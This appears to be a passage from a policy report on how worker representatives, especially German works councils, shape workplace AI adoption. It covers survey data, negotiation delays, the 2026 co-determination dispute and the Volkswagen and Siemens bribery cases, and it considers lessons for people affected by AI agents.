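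The choice of cases also makes representatives look more successful than they probably are. Doellgast and colleagues looked for examples of negotiation or consultation over AI, so they would probably have missed a company that installed monitoring software without objection. Haipeter and colleagues chose Deutsche Telekom partly because its council was very active. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, which introduces a research project on German works councils, describes worker voice as a largely unstudied influence on how firms use AI.

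### Places with weaker rights

The ILO collection includes cases where representatives had few rights, and some of them achieved little. IBM provides the clearest comparison, because its staff had far more influence in Germany, where the law required their consent, than in Japan. In 2019 IBM's Japanese company introduced AI software that rated employees on 40 items for use in pay reviews. The union demanded to know what the items were, IBM refused, and the union complained to a labour relations commission in 2020. Under a 2024 settlement, IBM Japan has to disclose how it uses AI in pay reviews and negotiate if the union has questions about the method. IBM's German works council already had an agreement in 2020 that banned automated decisions without human oversight.

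In South Korea, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries relied on individual consent when it installed facial recognition for about 18,000 subcontracted workers in 2024. All 191 subcontractors agreed, and 93% of the workers signed. The union said many signed under pressure, after managers told them refusing could endanger their contracts. More than 4,000 subcontracted workers then joined a campaign against the system.

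If these figures describe the same workforce, only about 1,300 people had not signed, so at least 2,700 of the protesters had formally consented to the system they were protesting. A worker's signature means little when the employer asking for it can fire the worker. The same problem could arise if a deployer asked outsiders individually to accept an agent's terms.

The union also obstructed the installation, and a court refused the company's request for an injunction. In December 2024 a labour commission ruled that the company had been wrong to discipline the union branch for the obstruction. Doellgast and colleagues do not report that the company gave up the system.

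Health workers in the Indian state of Haryana had to rely on protest alone. The government gave them work smartphones, then required them to install an app that let managers monitor and control the phones. Those who objected had to return their phones, which left them unable to work. About 15,000 people joined protests in several places, and officials stopped forcing workers to install the app. Third parties who each have one bad experience with a different AI agent would find it much harder to organise on that scale.

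In 2019 the union representing South African bank employees called a national strike over job cuts and branch closures, which it said the banks were using AI to justify. A labour court blocked the strike. The union later won severance payments, a pay rise and new positions for people who wanted to stay, but it could not bargain directly over the technology.

A union in the Dominican Republic held discussion groups about AI in call centres, where employers already monitor staff constantly and use the figures to justify dismissals. Most participants thought AI helped them do their jobs, which made it hard to organise them against surveillance. They may be right, or they may not yet have seen how employers could use AI against them. The union has decided to explain the risks and watch what happens.

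## Surveys and negotiation records: how often representatives are involved and how long it takes

Deutsche Telekom's works council is unusually active, so its record is a poor guide to ordinary German companies. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) draws on a broader telephone survey by the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin. All the companies surveyed had a works council. Interviewers spoke to a manager at 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and also to a council member, usually the chair, at 224 of them in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

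The sample leaves out companies with fewer than 50 employees and concentrates on industries that are likely to use AI. It also can't show what happens in workplaces without a council. Only 7% of German workplaces have a council, according to a study by the employer-friendly German Economic Institute cited in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*. These are mainly large companies, so councils still represent about a third of private-sector employees, down from half in 1996.

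### How often councils take part

In 2025, 35% of the councils took part in planning new technology, 53% in introducing it and 44% in monitoring its use. These figures cover new technology in general, including AI. With 233 interviews, each figure could be off by about six percentage points, and none had changed significantly since 2024.

The figure for planning is surprisingly low, given that German law requires employers to inform and consult the council at that stage. Either many employers ignore this duty, or many councils don't think hearing about a plan counts as taking part in it. Both weaken the council's influence, since a system is much easier to change before the company has chosen a supplier.

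Other answers did change between the two years:

| What works councils reported | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use. | 25% | 37% |
| They had enough opportunities for training. | 42% | 57% |
| They had done nothing to build up their own knowledge of AI. | 70% | 51% |
| They had used their right to an expert at the employer's expense. | 16% | 17% |
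| They disagreed with management about what counts as AI. | 22% | 28% |
| The company had a specific agreement on AI. | 4 companies | 31 companies |

The right to a paid expert has made less difference than its supporters probably hoped. Only about one council in six had used it, and councils reported that outside advice on AI had become harder to get. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack aren't sure why, but they suggest that general advice may no longer be enough for councils that have to judge a particular system. They also suspect that the growing disagreement over what counts as AI is partly about money, because a council can more easily make the employer pay for an expert if the system counts as AI.

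Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number with an AI agreement rose from 2 to 12, so a change in the sample can't explain the whole increase. But there were only 31 agreements among 233 companies, or about 13%, while 62% of all surveyed companies used AI in regular operation. Some companies cover AI in a general agreement on IT systems, and others may have agreements on single tools that the survey missed. Even so, a lot of AI is probably running without a written agreement in companies that have a works council, and the veto can't be delaying those systems.

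### Two worlds of co-determination

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack divide the companies into two "worlds". In about half, management regularly involves the council in decisions about technology. In the other half, councils report that they have no part in planning, introducing or overseeing it, and repeatedly have to fight for rights the law already gives them. Disputes there are typically about how long an AI system's trial may last, whether the council can bring in outside experts, whether the system will monitor performance, and what happens to the data. Both worlds appear in every industry surveyed, although cooperation is somewhat more common in larger companies.

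Calling the second half "conflict-ridden" may overstate the conflict. A council that takes no part in technology decisions might be fighting management in court, or it might have little interest in software. An uninterested council causes no delay and has no influence, but the survey's participation figures don't separate the two kinds.

The researchers also found that council members report readier acceptance of AI among employees where the council takes part. This fits the formal model in which a say for workers restores some of their goodwill. But the survey didn't ask employees themselves, and a council on good terms with management may well describe both its own involvement and the mood of the staff more favourably. Companies with good labour relations might also have had less resistance to AI whatever the council did.

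Press coverage has made the results sound stronger than they are. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* reports that management involves the council from the outset in about 53% of cases, but that figure is for introducing technology, and only 35% of councils took part in planning. The CHRO Association presents the same 53% as the share of works councils that introduce AI, although works councils don't introduce AI.

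### What is known about delay

The survey measured how often councils take part but not how long their involvement takes. Employers, unions and their advisers also mostly gave no figures when they discussed delay in 2026.

The employers' side makes the strongest claims about delay. The BDA, the umbrella organisation of German employers' associations, complains that co-determination is often slow and dangerously delays new work equipment and health protection rules. Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026), written by a law firm for employers, describes the co-determination right over monitoring technology as a frequent source of administrative work that can delay digital projects. Neither gives a typical delay or the number of projects affected.

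People more sympathetic to works councils accept that some delay happens. Krzywdzinski told heise online that consultation may occasionally slow the introduction of a system, but called the lost time a worthwhile investment. Gerst, who works on policy at the metalworkers' union IG Metall, lists delay among the common objections to employee participation, along with higher costs and diluted goals. The two sides disagree mostly about how much delay there is and whether it is worth it.

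None of these statements is based on a comparison of comparable cases. A fair test would compare companies of similar size and industry that introduced the same software, some with a council and some without. Researchers would also have to record when management decided to buy the software, when the council received the documents, when the two sides signed and when the software was technically ready. Without the last date, they would blame the council for months in which the IT department was still connecting the system to the company's databases.

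The length of a dispute is also a bad measure of how long it delays a system. IBM's union in Japan waited about four years for its settlement on AI in pay reviews, but IBM was already using the software and the union had no veto to stop it. A German works council that held up a system for three months might cost the employer more than the Japanese union did in four years.

Abandoned projects are another possible drawback of co-determination. In the Weizenbaum survey, 40 companies reported in 2025 that they had dropped an AI application in IT after a trial, 21 had dropped one in human resources and 15 in procurement. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute this to exaggerated expectations of what AI could do. Some works councils may have contributed to these decisions, especially in human resources, where their right over monitoring matters most. But the largest number was in IT, where companies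 mostly use AI for tasks such as network security and programming.

Councils have not stopped AI from spreading either. Among the surveyed companies, all of which had a council, the share with AI in regular operation rose from 50% to 62% in one year. Part of that rise comes from the change of sample, since the 160 companies surveyed twice had much smaller increases in most departments. In human resources, for example, AI use rose from 16% to 17% in those companies, compared with 18% to 25% in the whole sample. The survey included no companies without a council, so there is no way to tell from it whether AI would have spread faster without one.

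### Delay from the right and delay from late notice

A council can hold up software because it has a veto, but how long it does so depends partly on when the employer tells it about the plan. Suppose the council gets usable information in month *i*, the talks last *t* months, and the software would be ready in month *r*. Then

delay = *i* + *t* − *r*

or zero if the result is negative. With invented numbers for software that is ready nine months after management decides to buy it, the delay comes out as follows:

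| Council gets the documents | Length of talks | Agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 4 months | Month 4 | None |
| Month 8 | 4 months | Month 12 | 3 months |
| Month 0 | 12 months | Month 12 | 3 months |
| Month 8 | 12 months | Month 20 | 11 months |

In the second row, the employer could have avoided the whole delay by handing over the documents five months in. In the last row, eight of the eleven months of delay came from telling the council late, and the other three would remain even with perfect notice. Without the veto there would be no delay in any row, as an employer could fairly point out, but that doesn't help to decide between weakening the right and making employers give notice earlier.

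Employers' own advisers recommend early notice. Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026) advises companies to assess early whether they need to involve the works council. The CHRO Association claims that early briefings lead to shorter talks and narrower disputes, but it gives no numbers, and companies that brief their councils early may get on better with them anyway. Still, the advice is a bit more credible because it goes against the interests of an organisation that might prefer to blame the law.

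Poor information also makes the talks themselves longer. *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung* (Köhne, von Richthofen and Send, 2023), which draws on a workshop with 26 employee representatives, lists a lack of information about AI projects among the obstacles to negotiating over them. The CHRO Association describes the same problem from the employers' side. Councils depend on what the employer chooses to disclose, and often get only a general description that doesn't explain how the system works or what could go wrong. Sometimes the employer doesn't know either, because the supplier keeps the details secret.

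Councils can be unprepared too. Half of the councils in the Weizenbaum survey had done nothing to learn about AI. According to Gerst, councils seldom have enough time or information, and the gaps are larger in smaller companies. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), a model AI agreement with commentary from a research centre in Bochum, also notes that smaller firms are short of time. A council that first has to learn what a language model is will take longer to decide whether to accept one, even if the employer does everything right.

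Some delay does come from the right itself. A council with a veto can hold out for better terms, which is what makes the veto valuable. It may also hold out for something unrelated to the software. The CHRO Association points out that German councils often negotiate over AI at the same time as restructuring and layoffs. A council that is losing the argument over layoffs has a reason to leave the software agreement unsigned, and an outsider would find it hard to distinguish this from a long and honest discussion about data.

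Outsiders affected by AI agents would usually start in a worse position than anyone covered by the table. Scott Shambaugh first heard of the agent Rathbun when it sent him a code change, and it was already running by then. If he had had a right to object, using it even immediately would have interrupted the deployer's work, unless someone had told maintainers about the agent beforehand.

### The German dispute of 2026

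On 2 July 2026 the German government presented a package of 34 measures to support growth and employment. One is meant to make it easier and faster for companies to introduce software, updates and technical systems, including AI. According to Orrick, the government doesn't want to fundamentally challenge co-determination, and expects employers and unions to help develop concrete proposals first. The package would also strengthen one form of co-determination by making it harder for companies to avoid having employee representatives on their supervisory boards.

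In September, the employers' association BDA called for deadlines both for councils to respond and for the two sides to reach agreement. In especially urgent cases, it wants employers to be able to decide provisionally without waiting for the council's consent or a ruling by the conciliation board. It also wants smaller councils, fewer council members released from their normal work, online elections and virtual meetings.

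The BDA's president, Rainer Dulger, argued that jobs are also at risk when companies lose orders and fall behind on digital technology. He therefore said that procedures should be reviewed if they only delay necessary changes and give employees no extra protection. Dulger accepts that councils should represent employees' interests but says they are not "co-managers".

A provisional right to decide makes sense in some cases. A company under cyberattack might need software that records all traffic on its network, including what employees do online. It can't reasonably wait months for a ruling while the attackers copy its customer files. But German cases about software are usually less urgent than this, and an employer can easily call a project urgent when it is only behind schedule.

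The proposal would also change bargaining in cases that never reach the board. The employer now has a reason to compromise because it can't use the software without an agreement. If it could switch the software on provisionally, the council would be the side that wanted a quick ruling, while its members worked under the disputed system. A compromise might let urgent software run provisionally with its monitoring off, or with the records locked until the two sides agree. In the cyberattack, for example, the security team could see the traffic but supervisors could not.

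IG Metall rejected the employers' ideas the next day. In Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall*, André Arenz, the union's board member for co-determination, promised bitter resistance to anyone who treats works councils as a nuisance. He argued that councils protect employees' health, make working conditions fairer and stop managers from making decisions alone at the workers' expense. Like the employers, the union wants to modernise the Works Constitution Act, but with simpler elections and more co-determination.

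Arenz also claimed that companies with co-determination do better work and are demonstrably better prepared for the future. The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. German plants with a council had higher value added per worker after buying robots, but the economists who found this called it a pattern, not an effect of the council. Successful companies may be more likely to have a council in the first place.

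In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (February 2026), the DGB, the federation to which IG Metall belongs, had called for new and clear rules on co-determination. Its chair, Yasmin Fahimi, said there that the introduction of AI in German companies was often problematic. The unions do not oppose AI itself. IG Metall's guide for works councils, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, calls AI necessary to strengthen the German economy and a basis for skilled jobs.

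This probably explains why the DGB and the BDA reached only partial agreement in December. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that they agreed on the opportunities AI offers the economy, but not on the role of co-determination. The government had wanted them to draft proposals together, so it now has to wait longer or choose between the two sides.

The employers have not shown that co-determination is a major reason for slow adoption of AI. Most workplaces have no works council to delay it, and about two-thirds of private-sector employees work without one. *Employees Use AI*, a study by the economic research institute ZEW for the German labour ministry, found that more than half of employees already use AI at work, mostly without their employer having introduced it. ZEW concludes that companies lag behind what their staff want. If so, the lag is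 too widespread for works councils to be the main cause, although they could still be an important one in large companies.

Informal use also weakens the unions' case a little. If talks over an official AI tool drag on, staff may use their private accounts instead, and no agreement with the council will cover the data they enter there.

### Framework agreements, committees, trials and deadlines

Companies and councils have found several ways to spend less time on each system without changing the law. The most common advice is to negotiate once about types of use. The CHRO Association recommends one master agreement for the whole group or country, with a short addendum for each system. The agreement would set different duties for each type of use, such as supporting decisions, automating tasks, generating text and profiling people. A tool that drafts emails could start after a simple notice,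 while one that scores call-centre staff would still need the council's approval.

Categories last longer than product names, because companies may replace a tool within 18 months. They are also easier to get around. An email assistant might gain a function that shows managers how quickly each person replies, and the company could still treat it as a text generator. The agreement therefore has to apply to each function of a product separately.

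The first framework agreement may take longer than an agreement on a single tool. The CHRO Association warns employers that the wording they accept in 2026 will affect what they can negotiate in 2028, which gives both sides a reason to argue over every clause. It also says no set templates exist for AI agreements, but HUMAINE has published its annotated model agreement, and IG Metall's guide covers framework agreements. Part of Bitkom's guide discusses when an AI agreement is the right approach.

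A standing committee also saves time, because members from both sides meet on fixed dates even when no system is waiting for approval, so they already understand the technology when a system comes up. The CHRO Association suggests combining this with joint training and a single negotiating team for the employer. Without a single team, several departments negotiate separately with the same council, which can then insist that each department match the best terms it got from any of them. The risk for employees is that the few council members who meet managers every month may come to depend on what managers tell them.

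Trials let people find problems that they would miss in a document. IG Metall, a union with about 2,500 employees, ran one with its own staff. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, employees first tried AI together within protected limits. The union then used the experience to make binding agreements, which are meant to encourage more use of AI in some cases and rule it out in others.

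But a company can also use a trial to introduce a system without an agreement, which is one reason the length of trials is a common cause of conflict in the Weizenbaum survey. A council will find it hard to reject a tool that 300 employees have already used for a year. Royal Mail's 90-day limit on trials addresses this, and a council could also insist that the company delete the trial data and not use them to judge anybody.

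Whether a deadline reduces delay depends on what happens when it expires. If the employer may then go ahead alone, as is roughly the case in French consultation, it has a reason to wait out the talks. If the case instead goes automatically to a conciliation board with its own deadline, neither side gains much by stalling.

The starting date matters just as much. If a two-month period begins with the first announcement, an employer can use up most of it by sending the documents late. Starting the period when the council has everything it needs gives the employer a reason to send them at once. The two sides could still disagree about whether the documents are complete, so someone would have to settle such disputes quickly.

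Some questions may not be worth negotiating company by company. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Klengel (2026) argues that works councils do their best to limit the risks of AI, but that standards that cover more than one company will be indispensable in the medium term. Klengel directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation. Common standards would help small councils most, since hundreds of them could use the same rule on, say, how long a company may keep chat records. An industry-wide standard would also take time to negotiate, and it would fit some companies badly.

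### An example with a new model every five months

Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Suppose a German company wants its staff to use both models, and its works council and management need six months of talks for each. This is pessimistic, because a new model that changes nothing about monitoring may not need the council's agreement. Suppose also that the next model arrives after another five months, on 9 April 2027.

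| Rule for new models | Fable 5 allowed | Fable 5.2 allowed | Next model allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of talks for each, one after the other | 9 December 2026 | 9 June 2027 | 9 December 2027 |
| Six months of talks for each, at the same time if necessary | 9 December 2026 | 9 May 2027 | 9 October 2027 |
| Talks start again whenever a newer model comes out | Never | Never | Not while new models keep coming |
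| One agreement after six months, then a two-week review of updates | 9 December 2026 | 9 December 2026 | 23 April 2027 |

If the council handles one model at a time, the wait starts at six months and grows by a month with every release. Parallel talks keep the wait at six months, but they need more people, and the company is still always at least one model behind. Restarting the talks with each release, to avoid negotiating over an outdated model, is the worst choice because six months of talks can never finish if they start again every five months.

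The last row uses an idea from the CHRO Association, which advises the two sides to distinguish material changes from other updates. Material changes reopen the talks, while other updates need only a notice and a fixed review period. The agreement might count an update as material if the system collects new data about employees, shows data to more people, affects pay or dismissals, or starts acting without human approval. If Fable 5.2 does none of these things in this company, the council can review it while the first talks are ending, and the company can skip Fable 5.

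A material change need not delay the rest of an update. If the next model comes with a dashboard that shows how each employee uses it, the company could turn the dashboard off, switch to the model after two weeks, and negotiate only over the dashboard. If the parts of an update could not be separated and one update in five was material, the average wait would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.6 months, instead of six.

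Most of the risk is in deciding which updates are material. The employer knows more about the update and would like to avoid talks, so the council needs to be able to object within the two weeks and send the question to somebody neutral. The agreement should also list new conclusions about people as a material change, even if the company collects no new data. An older model might only sort employees' messages by topic, while a newer one could work out from the same messages who is about to resign.

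Such rules would be even more useful to outsiders, who deal with models from several developers at once. If three developers each released a model every five months, a group representing software maintainers would face a new one about every seven weeks. The group could not negotiate for six months over each model, but it might be able to check whether a new one lets agents do something the maintainers have not yet agreed to.

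## Criminal cases and pay disputes: how representatives are captured

A works council that reviews software quickly is only useful if it acts for the employees who elected it. German law tries to prevent capture by making council membership an honorary office. Members keep their normal wage but get nothing extra, and employers may not reward or punish them for their council work. Managers at Volkswagen and Siemens broke these rules for more than a decade, and court records describe their methods in detail.

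### Secret bonuses and expenses at Volkswagen

Klaus Volkert joined Volkswagen in 1969 and became a full-time works council member in 1978. From 1990 he chaired the councils for the Wolfsburg plant, the company and the whole group, and also sat on the supervisory board. The appeal ruling in his case, BGH (2009), comes from the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, and describes how his pay grew.

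In 1991 a commission of two company representatives and two council members, one of them Volkert, began setting the pay of full-time council members. By 1993 it had more than doubled Volkert's pay, to almost €200,000. In 1994 he asked the chief executive for better pay for managers and for himself. The request went to the personnel director, Peter Hartz, whom Volkswagen had appointed partly on Volkert's recommendation. Hartz bypassed the commission and arranged a secret yearly bonus for Volkert, which totalled €1.95 million over eleven years. Volkert's income peaked at almost €700,000 in 2002.

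Hartz also told Klaus-Joachim Gebauer, the manager who organised the councils' trips, to treat the council leaders generously. Volkswagen paid for prostitutes, private holidays, jewellery and tailored suits, often based on receipts that Gebauer wrote himself. Volkert's girlfriend had a contract that required no work, and Volkert wrote 19 invoices in her name totalling almost €400,000. Gebauer's claims cost the company another €1.2 million, bringing the total cost of the affair to about €3.5 million.

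Two employees questioned the expenses in 1997. Hartz replaced one of them and told the replacement not to check the claims, and from 2001 the claims needed only Gebauer's signature. In early 2004, Gebauer got drunk and misbehaved in a Berlin hotel, and the chief executive heard about it. Hartz had to bring back the second signature and ban the homemade receipts, and travel spending fell by 85%. The scandal became public in June 2005, according to The Local's *Former VW execs charged in corruption case* (2008).

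Hartz made a deal with prosecutors and received a two-year suspended sentence and a €576,000 fine, according to The Irish Times' *VW worker in bribery case jailed*. In February 2008 a court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison and gave Gebauer a one-year suspended sentence. Volkert was the first defendant in the case to go to prison, according to DW (2008). The main charge was breach of trust, which covers managers who misuse company money. Volkert was convicted of aiding and inciting it.

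The trial court found that the bonuses did not influence how Volkert led the councils. It found that Hartz wanted to keep Volkert's goodwill, and that neither man wanted Volkert to betray the workers. This finding is hard to test because we can't know how Volkert would have negotiated on normal pay. The biggest deal in the ruling, a four-day week with lower wages that avoided 30,000 layoffs, was a response to a crisis at Volkswagen in 1993, before the bonuses began. But a council leader who owes a large part of his income to one manager has a reason not to upset that manager, whatever either of them intends.

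### A rival employee association funded by Siemens

After an election in 1988, all the employee representatives on Siemens's supervisory board belonged to the union IG Metall. Senior managers wanted to weaken the union on the board and the works councils, and chose to do it through AUB, an association of supposedly independent employees. Its leader, Wilhelm Schelsky, chaired the works council in Erlangen.

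According to the appeal ruling (BGH 2010), Schelsky and Siemens agreed in 1990 that he would leave the company and build up AUB with its money. Siemens would supply staff for AUB's office, and its personnel departments would help pick candidates for council elections and let them know that standing for AUB was good for their careers.

Siemens made the payments through sham consulting contracts. By 2000 it had paid DM 26.2 million (about €13 million), first through an outside firm and then through a subsidiary. The subsidiary's managing director complained in 1998 that he no longer wanted this "Schweinkram" (filth) in his accounts. From 2001 to November 2006, Schelsky sent another 44 invoices, totaling €30.3 million, to a Siemens manager's home address. Internal auditors noticed irregularities in late 2005, but the manager got them to drop the matter.

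AUB could not have survived without this money. By 2006 between a third and a half of its members sat on works councils, though not all at Siemens. The trial court found that at sites where AUB was on the council, Siemens had reached many agreements that gave the company considerable economic advantages. This finding is much better evidence than the Volkswagen case that capture changes what a council agrees to. But the ruling doesn't list the agreements, so we can't tell from it whether any of them allowed more monitoring.

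In November 2008 the trial court sentenced Schelsky to four and a half years in prison and gave the manager a two-year suspended sentence and a fine. The Federal Court of Justice upheld Schelsky's convictions for fraud and tax offences but ordered a new hearing on part of the sentence. The fraud was against Siemens itself. In 2006 Schelsky had billed the company at least €3.2 million, ostensibly for AUB, which he meant to spend on sports sponsorship, private purposes and other companies. Siemens could not easily notice because it did not check how he spent the money.

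The tax offences arose because Siemens had deducted the payments as business expenses, which German tax law forbids for illegal benefits. IG Metall (2009), a rival of AUB and therefore not a neutral source, stressed that the attack on co-determination was decisive in the verdicts on both tax and breach of trust. A year later the Federal Court of Justice agreed about the tax offences but doubted the breach of trust, and dropped that charge against Schelsky.

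Under its reasoning, a charge of breach of trust works best against managers who got little for the company's money, and is least reliable when they succeed in capturing representatives. The offence protects a company's money, so a court has to subtract what the company gained from what it spent. In the Volkswagen case, Hartz had bought only goodwill that Volkert already owed the company. Siemens had bought useful agreements, which might have been worth more than the €30.3 million it spent.

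### Managers' pay for Volkswagen's council members

Volkswagen's later dispute was about pay that managers approved through official channels. The pay commission still existed, and managers confirmed its decisions by letter. Between 2011 and 2016 they gave four full-time council members raises and "voluntary" bonuses that cost the company more than €4.5 million above what comparable employees earned. BGH (2023) records the members' earlier jobs and their bonuses:

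| Council member | Earlier work at Volkswagen | Yearly bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the company-wide council | Assembly worker, later repairing faults | €374,000–560,000 |
| Chair at one plant | Assembly worker and quality inspector | €111,400–159,700 |
| Deputy chair at another plant | Car mechanic | €81,000–146,000 |
| Chair at a third plant | Assembly-line worker without vocational training | €98,000–141,600 |

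Prosecutors charged four Volkswagen managers with breach of trust. The trial court acquitted them in September 2021 because they had believed the payments were legal, partly because internal and external advisers had told them so. In January 2023 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals and ordered a new trial, because the trial court had not explained how Volkswagen generally set pay and bonuses, and had ignored the bonuses when it considered whether three of the managers knew they were doing wrong. Freshfields (2023), a law firm, notes that under the ruling, legal opinions bought as protection from liability do not generally excuse a manager.

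Under the court's strict test, the employer has to find people who had similar jobs and qualifications when the council member took office, and check how most of their careers progressed. If six out of ten comparable assembly workers later became team leaders in the normal course of events, the member can have a team leader's pay, but if only four did, the member normally can't. Negotiating with the board as an equal or having passed the company's management test makes no difference.

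This keeps the employer from paying for a member's performance on the council, which the employer cannot judge fairly. But it also means that a member who negotiates over thousands of jobs may earn an assembly worker's wage, and that a talented member could earn much more in management. Companies also complained of uncertainty. The Federal Labour Court lets members claim higher pay if they can prove that they would have got a better job had they not served on the council, while the criminal court refused to consider an exceptional career that the member might have had.

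Parliament amended the Works Constitution Act in July 2024. Volkswagen itself had asked for the bill to pass soon, according to an entry in the lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *24.026_Behebung der Rechtsunsicherheiten bzgl. der Vergütung von Betriebsratsmitgliedern*, 2024). When setting a member's pay, employers must still normally compare the member with colleagues from the time the member took office. But the employer and the council can now agree on a procedure for choosing these colleagues, and courts will correct the choice only if it is grossly wrong. A member can also receive the pay of a higher-paid job if they meet the company's requirements for it and the employer has not misused its discretion.

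The amendment gives honest companies more certainty but somewhat weakens protection against capture, because the employer and the council now settle the comparison between themselves, and both may prefer a generous one. Volkswagen's commission of 1991 had the same weakness. Disputes have also continued. In January 2025, the Landesarbeitsgericht Niedersachsen, the higher labour court in Volkswagen's home state, ruled on pay for a hypothetical career in management and on who has to prove it. The court lists the ruling among its important decisions.

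### Long tenure, dependence and trades

Money and career promises worked partly because the recipients had been in office so long. Volkert was a full-time council member for 27 years. A long-serving member knows the company well and is harder to fool, but after 20 years may have no realistic way back to their old job. If the office comes with management pay, losing an election also means a large cut in income. That gives the member a strong reason to stay on good terms with anyone who can help them keep the position, including the employer.

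An employer can also influence a council by limiting what its members know, without offering them anything. Most councils say management gives them too little information to understand the AI in use, and few call in an expert. A council that knows only what the employer tells it may approve a harmful system in good faith, and there would be no prosecution because nobody has committed a crime. For monitoring technology, this problem is probably more common than bribery.

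Trades are harder to judge. Suppose a call centre with 200 permanent employees plans to cut 20 jobs. It offers to keep everyone for three years if the council lets it score each employee from call recordings. The council might reasonably agree, much as Volkswagen's council accepted lower wages in 1993 to save jobs. The deal would be a sign of capture if the council's leaders got something for themselves, or hid the terms because they expected staff to object. A council could guard against this by publishing both halves of the deal before it signs and letting employees vote on it.

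### People in the recording who have no vote

Even an honest deal of this kind can be unfair to people outside the electorate. If the call centre also uses 30 agency workers, the software will score them too, but the job guarantee will not normally cover them. The council has then given up some of the agency workers' privacy, as well as its voters', to protect its voters' jobs.

A works council can also fail in the opposite way to serving the employer, by protecting the workers who elect it at the expense of outsiders. Such a council isn't corrupt, and its voters may be very satisfied with it. This failure appears several times in the evidence on works councils. German plants with a council hired fewer new people when robots arrived, and Deutsche Telekom's agreement on automation put subcontractors' work at risk first.

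One call recording can involve people with quite different rights:

| Person in the recording | Say in the call centre's works council | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent employee | Can vote and, after six months, stand for election | The works agreement applies directly. |
| Agency worker | Can vote if the assignment lasts more than three months, but can't stand | The agency may have its own council. |
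| Employee of an outside contractor | None | The contractor may have a council, but it bargains with the contractor. |
| Customer | None | Data protection law |

Agency workers are in the best position among the outsiders, although those on short assignments may leave before they can vote. A contractor's employees may have an excellent works council, but it has no authority over the company operating the software.

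Customers sometimes benefit by accident. If the council gets the recordings deleted after a week, the customers' voices are deleted too. In other cases, customers' interests conflict with the staff's. For example, the ruling on the blood donation service's Facebook page protected staff from public criticism, to the disadvantage of visitors who wanted to complain openly. Both groups had legitimate interests, but only the staff had an elected body to represent them.

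Most people affected by an AI agent are in the customers' position. Giving the deployer's staff a veto over the agent would help these people only where they wanted the same thing as the staff.

### How well the safeguards worked

German works councils are elected every four years, but employees at Volkswagen and Siemens couldn't take into account payments they didn't know about. Schelsky told the court that people would have stopped voting for AUB if Siemens's support had become known. Elections can therefore be a strong safeguard, but only if voters know who is paying the candidates; otherwise they are a weak one. The Siemens case also shows that an employer can interfere before voting starts, by deciding who is able to run a proper campaign.

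Volkswagen paid Volkert nearly €2 million extra even though his office was honorary. The office's honorary status gave the courts a clear standard for judging the payments, which under ordinary company law might have looked like a generous bonus for a valued colleague.

Council members are also protected from dismissal. An employer can normally dismiss them only for serious misconduct, and only if the council consents or a court overrides its refusal. This protects members from threats, but managers at Volkswagen and Siemens used rewards. The cases don't show whether the protection works, though it may be one reason the managers paid people instead of threatening them.

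The Works Constitution Act bans favouring or disadvantaging representatives, and section 119 makes doing so a crime with a maximum sentence of one year. The section also criminalises influencing a council election with threats or rewards. But prosecutors can act only if the employer, the election committee, a union represented in the workplace or one of the employee bodies asks them to. If an employer and a council leader are both happy with an illegal arrangement, neither is likely to report it.

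Volkswagen did file a complaint, but two authorised signatories signed it, and the BGH held in 2009 that the decision to file belonged to the company's board. The convictions of Volkert and Gebauer for favouring council members therefore fell away, although their sentences stayed the same. In the Siemens case, the BGH found that the payments had illegally influenced elections, but it upheld Schelsky's convictions only for fraud and tax offences. In both appeals, the convictions that survived rested on laws meant to protect company money or tax revenue, rather than on the law meant to protect employee representation.

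Ordinary accounting controls worked surprisingly well when they were enforced. Travel spending at Volkswagen fell by 85% because of a second signature, proper receipts and an order to give up the flat in Braunschweig where the men had met prostitutes. At both companies, staff or auditors had raised concerns, but someone more senior had overruled them. Warnings need to go to someone independent, because the manager in charge of the payments can't also decide whether to investigate them. If AI companies paid for a body to represent outsiders, it would need the same safeguard.

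### How common capture and obstruction are

Scandals at two companies are not enough to estimate how often capture happens. They came to light because of a drunken evening, bad bookkeeping and prosecutors, so they aren't a representative sample. Three exposed cases would imply six captured councils if half of such cases come to light, or 600 if only one in 200 does. Large companies also have more money for bribes and attract more attention from journalists, so these cases are even weaker evidence about a firm with 80 employees.

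The statistics on jobs and appraisals suggest that most German councils don't serve only the employer, but those averages could still include many captured councils. Secret ballots also make the damage hard to measure. In the Siemens case, the BGH said that prosecutors usually can't prove how a payment changed an election result, and it found it enough that the money had produced rival candidates who suited Siemens.

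A researcher could learn more by drawing a random sample of companies and comparing council members' pay with that of their former colleagues. This would reveal excessive pay but not secret funding. To measure the effect on monitoring, the researcher would also need to compare agreements, for example those from sites where AUB controlled the council with those from similar Siemens sites where IG Metall did. If AUB's agreements allowed more individual scoring and gave staff nothing extra in return, that would be fairly good evidence of capture.

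Only 7% of German workplaces, mainly large ones, have a works council, so most employers have no council to capture. Staff have to set one up themselves, and in many small firms probably nobody has ever suggested it.

Other employers prevent elections or make the council's work difficult. Such obstruction is also a crime under section 119, but prosecution requires a complaint, and a workplace electing its first council has no council to make one. The employees depend instead on an election committee, which the employer may be trying to prevent, or on a union with members there. Existing councils can complain, but about half of those in the Weizenbaum Institute's survey still had to fight repeatedly for their legal rights.

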